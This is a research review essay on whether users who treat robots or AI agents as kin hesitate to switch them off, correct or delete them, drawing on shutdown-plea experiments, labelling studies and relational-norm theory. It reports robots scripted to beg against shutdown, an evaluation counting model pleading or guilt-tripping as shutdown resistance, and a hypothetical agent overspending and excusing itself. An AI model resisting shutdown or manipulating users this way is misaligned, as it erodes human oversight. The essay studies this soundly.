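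In these studies, people treated a machine as family only where the stakes were small. None of the researchers observed the most important case, in which someone must decide whether to stop a "child" or "grandchild" that is putting another person at risk.

### Does Japanese religion explain robot kinship?

People who hear about the AIBO funerals often attribute them to Japanese religion. In this account, Shinto teaches that spirits inhabit rivers, trees and mountains, Buddhism has similar ideas, and Japanese people are therefore unusually ready to accept a robot as a living relative. Japanese roboticists regularly offer this explanation too. If it were correct, we could learn little about users elsewhere from findings in Japan.

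It has some basis. Japanese temples have held services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and Ōi's prayer for the AIBOs refers to a "sensibility particular to Japanese". But White and Katsuno are wary of treating "Japanese animism" as a single ancient belief. They cite scholars who link the growth of memorial services for objects in the late twentieth century to temples' need for new income, though Ōi firmly denies that money is his motive. Ōi also told them that no other priest performs a ceremony like his. He wrote the prayer himself, and it mentions cybernetics and Nobel's dynamite.

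Ōi's account of his own beliefs also fits poorly with the religious explanation. His teachers had told him that everything has consciousness, but he never understood what they meant until he encountered AIBO. A technology consultant called Matsunaga gave a simpler reason for thinking that possessions have spirits: "it's because I want to think so". White and Katsuno conclude that people learn to sense life in a robot, partly through play, and that engineers design robots to encourage this. Sony's engineers gave the original AIBO four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood, and owners themselves added death.

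The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson puts more weight on the state and industry. In Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), she discusses Innovation 25, a plan for a robot-assisted Japan that Shinzō Abe introduced during his first term as prime minister (2006–2007). The plan included an illustrated story about the Inobes, a fictional household of parents, children and grandparents whose robots do the housework and help with care. Robertson argues that the government hoped women would be more willing to marry, have children and live with elderly in-laws if robots took over some of the work. According to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), the plan set aside $26 billion over ten years to promote robot technology, which was supposed to help stabilise the traditional extended family.

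Officials and inventors also presented robots as family members. In 2010 Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, received a household register, which only Japanese nationals can have, that listed its inventor as "father". Robertson admits that this was a gimmick, but points out that the same language appeared outside Japan a few years later, when an American team introduced Jibo as "the first family robot" and the company Sen.se launched a monitoring device called Mother.

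Robertson's argument explains why family language appears in policy documents and advertisements, but it is less helpful in explaining why particular owners become attached. AIBO owners were already distraught when Sony dropped the product in 2006, so Innovation 25 can hardly have created their feelings, though Sony's design and marketing may have helped.

The other field studies suggest that people don't need a particular religion to treat a machine as family. The Roomba enthusiasts lived in America and Europe. Of the 35 Korean Americans who lived with a Hyodol for four months, 26 were Protestants and only two were Buddhists, yet some of the group treated the doll as a grandchild. Religion may matter more to how people part with a machine. Ōi's ceremony gave AIBO owners an accepted way to say goodbye before A-FUN took their robots apart, while the family who exchanged Spot just had to send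 the robot back to the company.

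## Do people hesitate to switch off a machine they have bonded with?

Many people hesitate, but usually for less than a minute, and most then switch the machine off. Ethnographers rarely see this moment, but psychologists have staged it in laboratories since 2007, timing the hesitation and counting the people who refuse. In the experiment with the most refusals, about three in ten people who heard a robot beg to stay on left it running. The begging seems to have mattered more than how friendly the robot had been beforehand.

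"Bonded" overstates what happened in these experiments. Participants had known the robot for between two and fifteen minutes, and nobody had introduced it as a relative. The robots had also done nothing wrong, so participants had no pressing reason to stop them. The results show how people treat a lifelike stranger, and we can only guess how far they apply to a "grandchild" of four months or a chatbot "wife" of two years.

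### A cat robot that begged

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used the iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. Each participant spent eight minutes alone with the robot, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with it as a partner. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, which gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

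Participants had read that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot immediately started to beg. Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off, and its speech slowed as they turned it. Nobody urged them on, and they could have left the robot running.

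All 38 participants in the final analysis switched the machine off, but they differed in how long they took. The researchers had excluded another 11, mostly because of a software fault.

| How the robot behaved | Participants | Average time until it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Clever and agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Clever and disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor player, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
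| Poor player, disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

People were slower to switch off a clever or agreeable robot, and both effects were statistically significant. But Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with "great care" because the groups were so small. The times also include the robot's begging, since the clock started when the experimenter gave the instruction. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so people hesitated before they turned it, and the robot's slowing voice did little to stop them once they had started.

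In a radio report from KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalled that participants argued with the robot, telling it they were sorry but really had to switch it off, and then still didn't do it for a while.

Bartneck and colleagues take the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. Enjoyment of its company is a less likely explanation, because participants whose robot played poorly apparently enjoyed the game more but switched it off sooner. The experiment can't show how much of the delay the begging caused, because every participant heard it.

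### Thirteen people who left the robot on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) compared people who heard a robot plead not to be switched off with people who didn't. The analysis covered 85 participants, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. As in the iCat study, a hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies.

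Half the participants had a friendly conversation with Nao, which joked and talked about itself. With the other half, Nao was polite but functional, recording each answer and moving on. Afterwards the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With about half of each group, Nao then cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark. Two cameras recorded what people did.

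Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on (30.2%). Of the 42 who heard nothing, one did (2.4%). The difference is about 28 percentage points. With groups of this size, its standard error is

√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 points.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 13 to 42 percentage points (28 ± 1.96 × 7.4). Newcombe's method, which is more reliable when a count is as low as one, gives nearly the same result, 13 to 43. The plea almost certainly kept some people from switching the robot off, but the true share could be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five.

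The other 30 people who heard the plea waited an average of 10.0 seconds before trying to switch Nao off, compared with 4.7 seconds for people who heard no plea. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after Nao had finished speaking, so the length of the plea does not explain the difference.

Nobody spared the iCat, even though it was about to lose its memory forever, while 13 people spared Nao, which faced only an ordinary shutdown. The most likely reason is that Bartneck and colleagues gave people an instruction, while Horstmann and colleagues gave them something closer to an option, though Horstmann's participants disagreed about whether the announcement was a request or a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which every participant gave a robot electric shocks up to the maximum voltage when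 told to, despite showing compassion for it.

If this is right, laboratory experiments in which a researcher orders the shutdown will understate how reluctant people are at home, where usually nobody gives the order. But a user at home may also have their own reason to switch the machine off, such as an alarming bill, while the people who interacted with Nao had none.

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left Nao on to explain why in writing. Thirteen of them had heard the plea and one had not. Some gave more than one reason.

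| Reason for leaving the robot on | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for it because it was afraid | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had been given a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Feared doing something wrong | 2 |
| Was surprised by its objection | 1 |

The simplest motive for sparing a robot is the belief that it can be hurt, and pity for a frightened robot fits that belief. "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared," wrote a 21-year-old man. Respect for the robot's will is a different motive, since a person could think it wrong to override a clear refusal even if the robot would not suffer. Participants hardly mentioned loyalty or a shared history, as one would expect after ten minutes with the robot. The closest comment came from another 21-year-old man: "it was fun to interact with him, therefore I would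 have felt guilty".

Written explanations are weaker evidence than the videos because people may not know why they did something and may want to sound kind. At least five of the reasons in the table are unrelated to kindness. Someone who wants to see what a begging robot will do next, or is afraid of breaking it, would look as reluctant on camera as someone who feels sorry for it.

### The plea worked better after a cold conversation

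The plea was less effective after the friendly conversation than after the functional one, though it should have been more effective if affection were holding people back. Electronics360, a trade publication, reports that five of the 13 people who refused had had the friendly conversation and eight the functional one. The average times in the paper imply that there were 21 people in the friendly group and 22 in the functional group.

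| Earlier conversation | Did Nao plead? | Left it on | Average wait among those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | 1 of 42 across both groups without a plea | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | No | (as above) | 4.3 seconds |
| Friendly | Yes | 5 of 21 (24%) | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | Yes | 8 of 22 (36%) | 14.4 seconds |

When the robot pleaded, people waited about one second longer after a friendly conversation and about ten seconds longer after a functional one. That contrast was statistically significant. The difference in refusals was not, and its 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points more refusals with the friendly robot to 40 points more with the functional one. The waiting times also need some caution, because the 14.4-second average comes from only 14 people, whose times varied so much that a few very slow participants could account for much of it.

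The experiment found no sign that friendliness strengthened the robot's plea not to be switched off. Participants liked the friendly Nao more, and people who liked it more felt somewhat more stressed afterwards, but they were not slower to switch it off. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for a companion someone has had for years. If it does, the user might dread deleting it and still do so without delay.

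Horstmann and colleagues attribute the result to surprise. The functional robot had shown no sign of feelings or wishes, so its outburst contradicted what people had learned about it, and they needed time to make sense of the change. This fits their finding that the pause was longest among people keen on technology, who may simply have been fascinated.

Another possibility is that the friendly Nao's earlier claims had made it hard to believe. It had told people that it once ate a pizza as big as itself and that it was looking forward to presents on its birthday. People who took those claims as jokes had good reason to take its fear of the dark as another. The functional Nao had never made anything up. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a functional robot end with an unexpected but unemotional message, such as a warning about unsaved data. If people paused just as long,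 surprise would be enough to explain the delay.

In the iCat study, by contrast, people took longer to switch off the agreeable robot. The two studies may have varied different things, though. The agreeable iCat was considerate towards its partner during a joint task, while the friendly Nao mostly chatted about itself. People might feel more obliged to a considerate teammate than to an entertaining talker. Someone who calls an AI agent "my son" because it does the accounts every week may be closer to the iCat's partner, but that is speculation based on groups of eight and eleven people.

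### Children who disapproved but kept quiet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 American children aged 9, 12 and 15 watched an adult put a robot away. Each child first spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it.

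In the middle of the game a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that it was no longer needed and had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter led it into the closet by the arm anyway. The children did not have to do anything, so the study can show whether they would speak up for a robot but not whether they would switch one off.

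Hardly any of the children spoke while Robovie was being put in the closet. About 1% made a minimal verbal response, and 3% said something more, such as "Woah!" More than half looked at the first experimenter, perhaps to find out how to react. In the interview that followed, 54% said it had not been all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98%) would have objected to treating a person this way, and none would have objected to putting away a broom. The 15-year-olds were less likely to object to Robovie's treatment (37%) than the 9-year-olds (57%) or the 12-year-olds (70%).

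Most of these children later said they disapproved, but nearly all of them had sat and watched silently. Children have obvious reasons not to challenge an adult in a laboratory, so their silence does not mean that their later disapproval was insincere. It does mean that asking people how a robot should be treated is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

The children's idea of friendship with a robot also allowed for owning and selling it. Seventy-seven per cent thought that Robovie could be their friend, and 60% that it had feelings, but only 14% thought that a person could not own it, and 11% that a person could not sell it. Kahn and colleagues summarise a study of more than 3,000 posts in AIBO owners' forums that found something similar. One owner wrote that he considered his AIBO part of the family. Owners treated AIBO as a social being in 59% of the posts but gave it moral standing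 in only 12%, for instance by writing that it had rights or deserved respect.

Robovie's session also included a small test of whether children would correct the robot. It complimented them on their orange shoes, though their shoes were not orange, and 58% did not correct it. When the interviewer asked these children why, 37% mentioned politeness or awkwardness. "I just sort of met him, don’t want to like embarrass him," one said. People show this courtesy to new acquaintances, and it could well fade in someone who has lived with the machine for a year.

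### Later experiments with robots

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied how people interpret the shutdown itself. They used an industrial robotic arm that could not speak and did not look human. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm, again controlled by a hidden person, leaned in and followed their work. The students then pressed a button to turn it off.

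For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in such a robot. Most of these students described the arm as if it had died. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped, and most said it had gone to sleep. This second group also rated the arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more lifelike. All 40 students attributed something human or animal to the movement.

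People saw this movement only after they had pressed the button, so it can't have affected that decision. A person who felt that they had killed the arm might be slower to press the button next time, but Oberlender and Erel tested each student only once. To their knowledge, nobody had directly explored how people interpret and react to an ordinary shutdown before.

The closest study to a replication of the plea experiment is a 2024 one by Őrsi and colleagues, summarised by Oberlender and Erel, in which a robot again asked people not to turn it off. Participants with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on than those with negative attitudes. Horstmann and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the plea experiment, where people with strongly negative attitudes took about as long to turn the robot off whether or not it pleaded.

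In both cases the researchers measured opinions about robots in general, which people hold before the experiment starts. Anyone testing whether kinship makes people give in to a plea would need to measure these opinions first.

### Do users treat chatbots as fictional characters?

The philosopher Tom Roberts expects much less reluctance than these experiments might suggest. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, he argues that people treat chatbots like characters in films and novels, and have "few qualms" about rebooting them, wiping their memory or switching them off at the wall.

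In the abstract of his 2026 paper, which Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reprints, Roberts doubts that fluent language is good evidence that chatbots have minds, because feeling and perceiving seem closely tied to having a living body. People who share his doubt still confide in chatbots and grow fond of them, which he explains as make-believe. Users imagine that they are talking to someone with thoughts and experiences, and they help write the story as they go. The warmth they feel is real, but in his words "we know that little is at stake, morally speaking".

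Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) had already argued that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a game of make-believe. Roberts applies this view to resetting a chatbot or switching it off. His argument is philosophical, and others would have to measure the behaviour it predicts.

Some of the evidence fits it well. When Nao kept quiet, 41 of 42 people tried to switch it off, typically within a few seconds, even if it had just told them about its birthday. The AIBO posts fit too, because many owners saw the robot as a companion but few of the posts gave it moral standing.

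Roberts's account also fits what people say about chatbots they have no particular tie to. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults to rate 26 things on what each could feel and how wrong it would be to harm it. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated harming any of the AI systems as more wrong than harming a rock but less wrong than harming an ant. These are stated attitudes, based on a picture and a two-sentence description. Many users of companion apps might rate their own AI differently.

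The 13 people who left Nao on are harder to explain. Roberts could reply that they were playing along, like a parent who agrees not to sit on a child's imaginary friend. They lost nothing by leaving it on. His account could also explain why the friendly robot's plea had less effect, if its tall stories had made it obvious that the conversation was a game. Researchers could test this by charging people five euros to leave the robot on. Those who were only playing along should switch it off, while those who thought it was really frightened might pay.

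Some people worry about chatbots being bored or lonely while they are away, although Roberts also says that we don't. Examples include the Replika user who felt negligent despite knowing that the chatbot was a program, and the Hyodol users who felt guilty about their doll.

Other users sincerely believe that AI systems have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) notes a "striking increase" in how often the public and users attribute minds to these systems. On Roberts's view, someone who believes that a chatbot can suffer is mistaken, but they aren't pretending, so his reason for expecting few qualms doesn't apply to them.

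Roberts explains why users might feel little guilt towards the machine, but not why they might fear losing a shared history, which is the biggest gap in the account. Neuroscience News compares wiping a chatbot's memory to closing a book, but a reader can open the book again, while a user who erases two years of conversations permanently loses something they helped to write.

The Star's *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI* (2026) describes a possible example, from an interview with a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months. Its poor memory and generic statements frustrated her, but when asked why she didn't just stop, she said that she had come too far and couldn't "delete him". This is a single remark in an opinion column, and her relationship was with a partner rather than a relative. The remark is also ambiguous, since she might have meant that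 deletion would harm "him", that she would lose too much, or that she felt unable to break a habit.

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) raises the related objection that the comparison with fiction is useful but does not settle worries about emotional dependency and exploitation. People can depend on something they know is invented. If someone keeps a harmful companion running, it makes little difference to user oversight whether they do so out of pity or because they depend on it.

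### Nobody has tested this with an AI agent

There seems to be no published experiment in which people had to shut down a language model they had been using, and none that measured the real shutdown of an AI agent. Researchers have instead studied how models respond to news of their own shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test of this, with prompts such as "Please confirm you have no objection to tonight's permanent shutdown." The evaluators count it as resistance if a model pleads, plays on the user's guilt or asks the user to argue on its behalf, but they do not measure whether a user would give in.

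The robot experiments may not predict what chatbot users would do. A chatbot has no body that slumps when its power is cut, which might make it easier to switch off. Of the AIs in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people thought it most wrong to harm a robot dog. But Nao made the same scripted plea to everybody, whereas a language model could remind a particular user of the night it talked them through a divorce. Some commercial companion apps already plead with users who try to leave.

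An experiment with an AI agent could also give people a reason to switch it off, which none of these experiments did. Researchers could let people work with an agent for a month, then have it start overspending from a dummy account. If it begged half of them not to stop it, comparing the two groups' losses would show how much the plea added. A 14-second pause does no harm with a toy robot on a desk, but an agent placing orders could complete several in that time.

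## Does it matter which relative the machine is taken to be?

The choice of relative probably matters, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment seems to have presented the same machine to some people as a child and to others as a mother, a spouse or a pet. Researchers have instead changed a machine's name, history, apparent age or job title without changing the machine itself. A few words were sometimes enough to change how people treated it. But in the one experiment that measured how well people checked an AI's work, the label mattered only to people whose employers already used it.

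A theory of human relationships suggests that thinking of a machine as "my child" and thinking of it as "my mother" should have opposite effects on how users respond to its mistakes. If so, a study that grouped together everyone who calls an AI "family" could find no effect even if both labels had strong ones.

### A toy called Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small insect-like toy robot with a mallet. Participants first watched the toy, which moved for some of them and lay still for others. About a third then read that it was called Frank, he was friendly but easily distracted, and his favourite colour was red. Another third read about a nameless "object" that had been in the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building, and the rest read nothing.

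| What participants had read | Average wait before striking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.53 seconds |
| The story about Frank | 5.44 seconds |
| The story about a nameless object | 6.06 seconds |

Each story added about two seconds, but the evidence for either one alone is thin. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and both results only just reached significance. The two stories together had a much clearer effect when the toy lay still, raising the average wait from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds. With a moving toy, the difference was small enough to be chance.

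Frank's name and personality had no detectable effect beyond that of his history. Family labels usually come with a history too. A woman who calls a robot her son has probably lived with it for some time, and that time may explain her reluctance to correct it, report it or shut it down better than the label does.

People who scored high on a standard measure of concern for others waited longer before hitting the toy with a mallet (6.39 seconds, against 3.55 for low scorers), which suggests that at least some of the hesitation was sympathy. One participant felt for the toy because they had also been at the laboratory for only a few months. But the toy had done nothing wrong, and hitting it is very different from correcting a machine's mistakes.

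### Toddlers and eye doctors

The closest thing to a child label comes from Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first study, 140 Americans planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. The researchers told four groups that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and gave a fifth group no description. Hired customer-support workers typed the replies without knowing how the bot had been described to each participant.

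People expected less of the bot when it was described as a toddler or a teenager, but liked it more after using it. On a five-point scale, their willingness to keep using it averaged 4.25 for these two descriptions combined and 3.42 for the two that sounded competent. They were also more willing to cooperate with a bot that sounded warm and not very competent, and of the four descriptions only "toddler" was both. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people compare what they get with what they expected, so they are impressed when a bot described as a toddler can book a hotel.

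The same low expectations might lead people to forgive a "child" its mistakes. The study can't show this, because competent humans were doing the bot's work and there were few mistakes to forgive. It recorded attitudes, and nobody had to correct the bot or shut it down. "A toddler" is also different from "your toddler", because most people would let a stranger's child scribble on a restaurant menu but might stop their own.

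*Caregiving role in human-robot interaction* (2013) varied who looks after whom. Sixty college students met Nao, the humanoid robot from the plea experiment. Nao either examined the student's eyes like an eye doctor or played a patient while the student helped to calibrate its eyes. Students saw the robot more positively when it cared for them, and the benefit they felt they got explained their greater satisfaction and trust.

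Penn State announced this result under the title *Robot mom would beat robot butler in popularity contest*, though the experiment included neither a mother nor a butler. The task also changed with the role: one group received advice about their eyesight, and the other did a chore for a robot. At most, the result suggests people trust a machine more when it does what a parent does. That could make them check it less, but the students only filled in a questionnaire.

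### An employee called ALEX-3

The best experiment on labels and oversight tested workplace labels rather than family ones. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources five documents with errors in them and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Everyone got the same documents, but some managers read that they had drafted them with an AI tool, while others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee. The trial ran in January 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026).

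Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked in such organisations.

| Managers whose firms list AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | down 0.07, or about 16% |
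| Asked for another review, when asking could cost them money | 50% | up 22 points |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

The "human employee" label did not have these effects, so the managers were not simply trusting a subordinate. Wiles and colleagues conclude that they treated an AI employee as something between a tool and a person. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that a manager at one organisation told the researchers that when their AI agent goes wrong, people ask why "Kevin" made a mistake.

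These results come from a small subgroup of about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label, if its share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. Firms that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern and found that none reproduced it.

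If the finding holds up, a label changes what people do only if it is believable. Telling someone new to a chatbot that it is their daughter may have no effect, but the same label could matter a great deal to someone who has used it every day for a year. The managers also found fewer errors but asked for more outside review, so a label can weaken one kind of oversight while strengthening another.

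### What people expect of each relative

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, sort relationships by four functions that people expect them to serve:

- **Care** means meeting the other person's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- **Transaction** means exchanging benefits and keeping count so that the exchange stays fair.
- **Hierarchy** coordinates people who have unequal authority over each other.
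- **Mating** covers finding and keeping a sexual partner, and possibly raising children together.

People expect different things from different types of relationship. Americans in an earlier study thought siblings should care for each other a lot, keep little track of what they owe each other and have little authority over each other, and they firmly ruled out mating. They expected more hierarchy and transaction between a boss and an employee, and less care. These expectations were better than genetic relatedness or closeness at predicting how other participants would judge particular actions. For example, people thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in a relationship with strong hierarchy, and worse to ignore someone's emotional needs in one with strong care.

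Parents, siblings and spouses all score high on care. They differ much more in who has authority, and this should decide who may correct whom. The predictions below are inferences from the theory, which Earp and colleagues did not apply to correcting or deleting an AI. The original research did not include pets, so the pet row relies on ordinary experience.

| The AI is treated as | Who has authority | Correcting and overruling it | Deleting it |
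|---|---|---|---|
| A child | The user | More often, as part of bringing it up | Very hard, since parents are supposed to keep their children |
| A parent | The AI, though less so if the user is an adult | Less often, because the user defers | Hard, out of gratitude or dependence |
| A spouse | Neither | The user objects, then may settle for a compromise | Hard, but people do divorce |
| A sibling | Neither, or slightly the elder | Freely, in both directions | Hard, though siblings can drift apart |
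| A pet | The user | By training, with little blame | Easier, since owners do rehome pets |

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to machines. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world ten years from now and say how the two parties in each of seven relationships should behave. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to the AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly all the relationships, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher.

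If people don't think a student should defer to an AI teacher, they may not defer to an AI mother either. And if they don't think they owe an AI care, they should find an AI child easier to delete than the table suggests. But these are attitudes that a general sample stated about a hypothetical machine, and someone who already calls a chatbot "Mum" presumably accepts some of what the respondents rejected.

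The only family role in the survey was the long-term romantic partner. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) explain that it is "difficult to imagine" an AI as a parent, sibling or extended family member, at least for the foreseeable future, and suggest studying other roles instead. However, South Korean welfare offices had already been giving out robot "grandchildren" for years.

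Earp and colleagues call these relationships "layered", because the user is really doing business with the company behind the machine. That company limits what a "parent" can do, since an update can undo the months a user has spent teaching an agent to be careful with money.

### One mistake under three labels

Suppose a woman has an AI agent that pays her household bills, and she has told it to ask before spending more than €200. It renews her car insurance for €900 without asking. Her response could depend on what she thinks the agent is.

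If she sees the agent as "my tool", she is likely to think she set it up wrongly. She cancels the policy, checks the settings and takes away the agent's permission to make payments. If she finds a better product, she deletes this one without hesitation. But she may not report the fault, because people don't usually complain to a manufacturer about what they believe is their own mistake. The tool label could therefore be the best one for getting users to stop the agent, but a poor one for getting them to warn others.

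If she thinks of the agent as "my child", she tells it what it did wrong, makes it repeat the rule and checks its next few payments. She may well catch a second error sooner than the first woman would. But if the agent overspends again in March and again in May, she is more likely to try another explanation than to get rid of it. She may also be embarrassed to tell the company, as a parent might rather pay for a broken window than have the neighbours talk about it.

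If she sees the agent as "my mother", she may not find out about the payment for weeks, because few people audit their mother's spending. When she does, she assumes there was a good reason. She asks, the agent replies that the price was about to go up, and she lets the payment stand. This is the most worrying of the three cases, because a language model can nearly always produce a plausible reason.

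Even so, a user who thinks of the agent as a mother may not defer to it. A daughter whose mother has started paying bills twice will often take over the chequebook. Someone who thinks of the agent as an elderly, forgetful parent might supervise it more closely than someone who thinks of it as a clever child. To predict what users will do, a researcher would have to ask them what kind of mother they have in mind.

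### Kinship as a reason to supervise

Relatives can be strict supervisors, so the user to worry about may be one who feels nothing for an agent and never checks its work as long as the bills get paid.

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) argue much more broadly for kinship with AI. The four Indigenous writers draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and stress that they don't speak for their communities. They object to treating AI as a tool or a slave, and propose including it in a circle of relationships built on respect and reciprocity. People have obligations under this kind of kinship. The paper quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect includes accepting "self-discipline" so as to act responsibly toward other forms of life. In the Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative, the person who wants the relationship is expected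 to give away their possessions.

This is very different from an app that lets a lonely customer call it "daughter" for a monthly fee. If relatives have duties to each other, then a machine that cheats its user, or a company that directs it to, has broken those duties, and the user has grounds to object. Lewis and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it is a reasonable reading. The Hawaiian contributor comes closest to discussing correction, describing teaching as reciprocal and asking readers of an online language project to point out mistakes.

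The essay also shows that people whose traditions extend kinship beyond humans do not automatically accept AI as kin. The Cree contributor raised the idea at a dinner with mostly Native friends, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote that AI had already been advanced as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert, readily supplied the words for an AI younger sibling or older sister, but said that he would accept an AI into his own circle only "with a proviso" and that many Cree people would flatly refuse. Such people seem to want to know who made the machine, and for what purpose, before they call it a relative, and few users of companion apps are likely to be so careful.

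The main problem with basing supervision on kinship is that parents correct their children but don't delete them, and correction assumes that the relationship will continue. A "parent" may be an excellent supervisor when the agent's fault is something the user can fix. But patient teaching won't remove a fault in the underlying model, and the user's diligence could keep a dangerous system running longer because each correction may feel like progress.

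The difference may be smaller for a temporary stop. Parents send children to bed, and a user could likewise pause an agent overnight. Some people have gone further with machines they thought of as family, including the couple who wiped a dead mother's aibo and the Korean Americans who returned the dolls they regarded as "grandchildren". Handing a doll back to somebody may be easier than erasing it, however. The clearest prediction is therefore that calling an AI a child will make users more likely to correct it and less likely to delete it permanently, with little effect on whether they pause it.

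### An experiment that could settle the question

Such an experiment would need to separate the effect of the family word from the effects of everything that usually comes with it. Researchers could give all participants the same bill-paying agent for two months, with a small real budget, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would get a plain description of the software. The second would be given a name and backstory for the agent. The third and fourth would get the same name and backstory, but the agent would be described as "your child" or "your mother" and would occasionally use the matching word in its messages. Comparing the last two groups with the second would show what the family word adds, which the experiment with Frank could not.

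Everyone should also be told the agent's true error rate. Otherwise people might check the "child" more because they expect children to be incompetent, as the travel-planning study suggests they would. The two months matter because the ALEX-3 experiment found effects only where the label was already believable. Some participants will never accept the label, but researchers should still count them in the group they were assigned to, because those who do accept it may be the most attached.

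In the first month, the agent would then make errors that stop once the user points them out. In the second month, it would start overspending and correction would not fix it, so the user could protect the budget only by stopping the agent. Researchers would record separately whether each user corrected, overruled, paused, deleted or reported the agent, and how much money the user lost before acting.

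The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose half the people with the named assistant delete it and researchers want to detect a fall to 40% with the "child". With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384 people.

Four groups would need about 1,540 people in total. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take only about 90 people per group, but there is no good reason to expect a single word to have an effect that large.

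If the "child" group corrected more and deleted less than the group with the named assistant, willingness to correct and willingness to shut down would have moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If the "mother" group caught fewer errors, authority would matter as well as affection. If all three groups with a backstory behaved alike, the family word would have added little, and researchers could concentrate on attachment and shared history. Even then, results from a "daughter" assigned for two months might reveal little about how people treat one they chose and kept for two years. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do about participants who refuse to give the agent back, and it would be useful to count them.

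## Are attached users less likely to correct an AI's mistakes?

Attached users may be less likely to correct an AI's mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on bad guidance were more common when the user seemed attached to the chatbot. This doesn't prove attachment made people less critical, because warm chatbots also make more mistakes and agree more often with users who are wrong.

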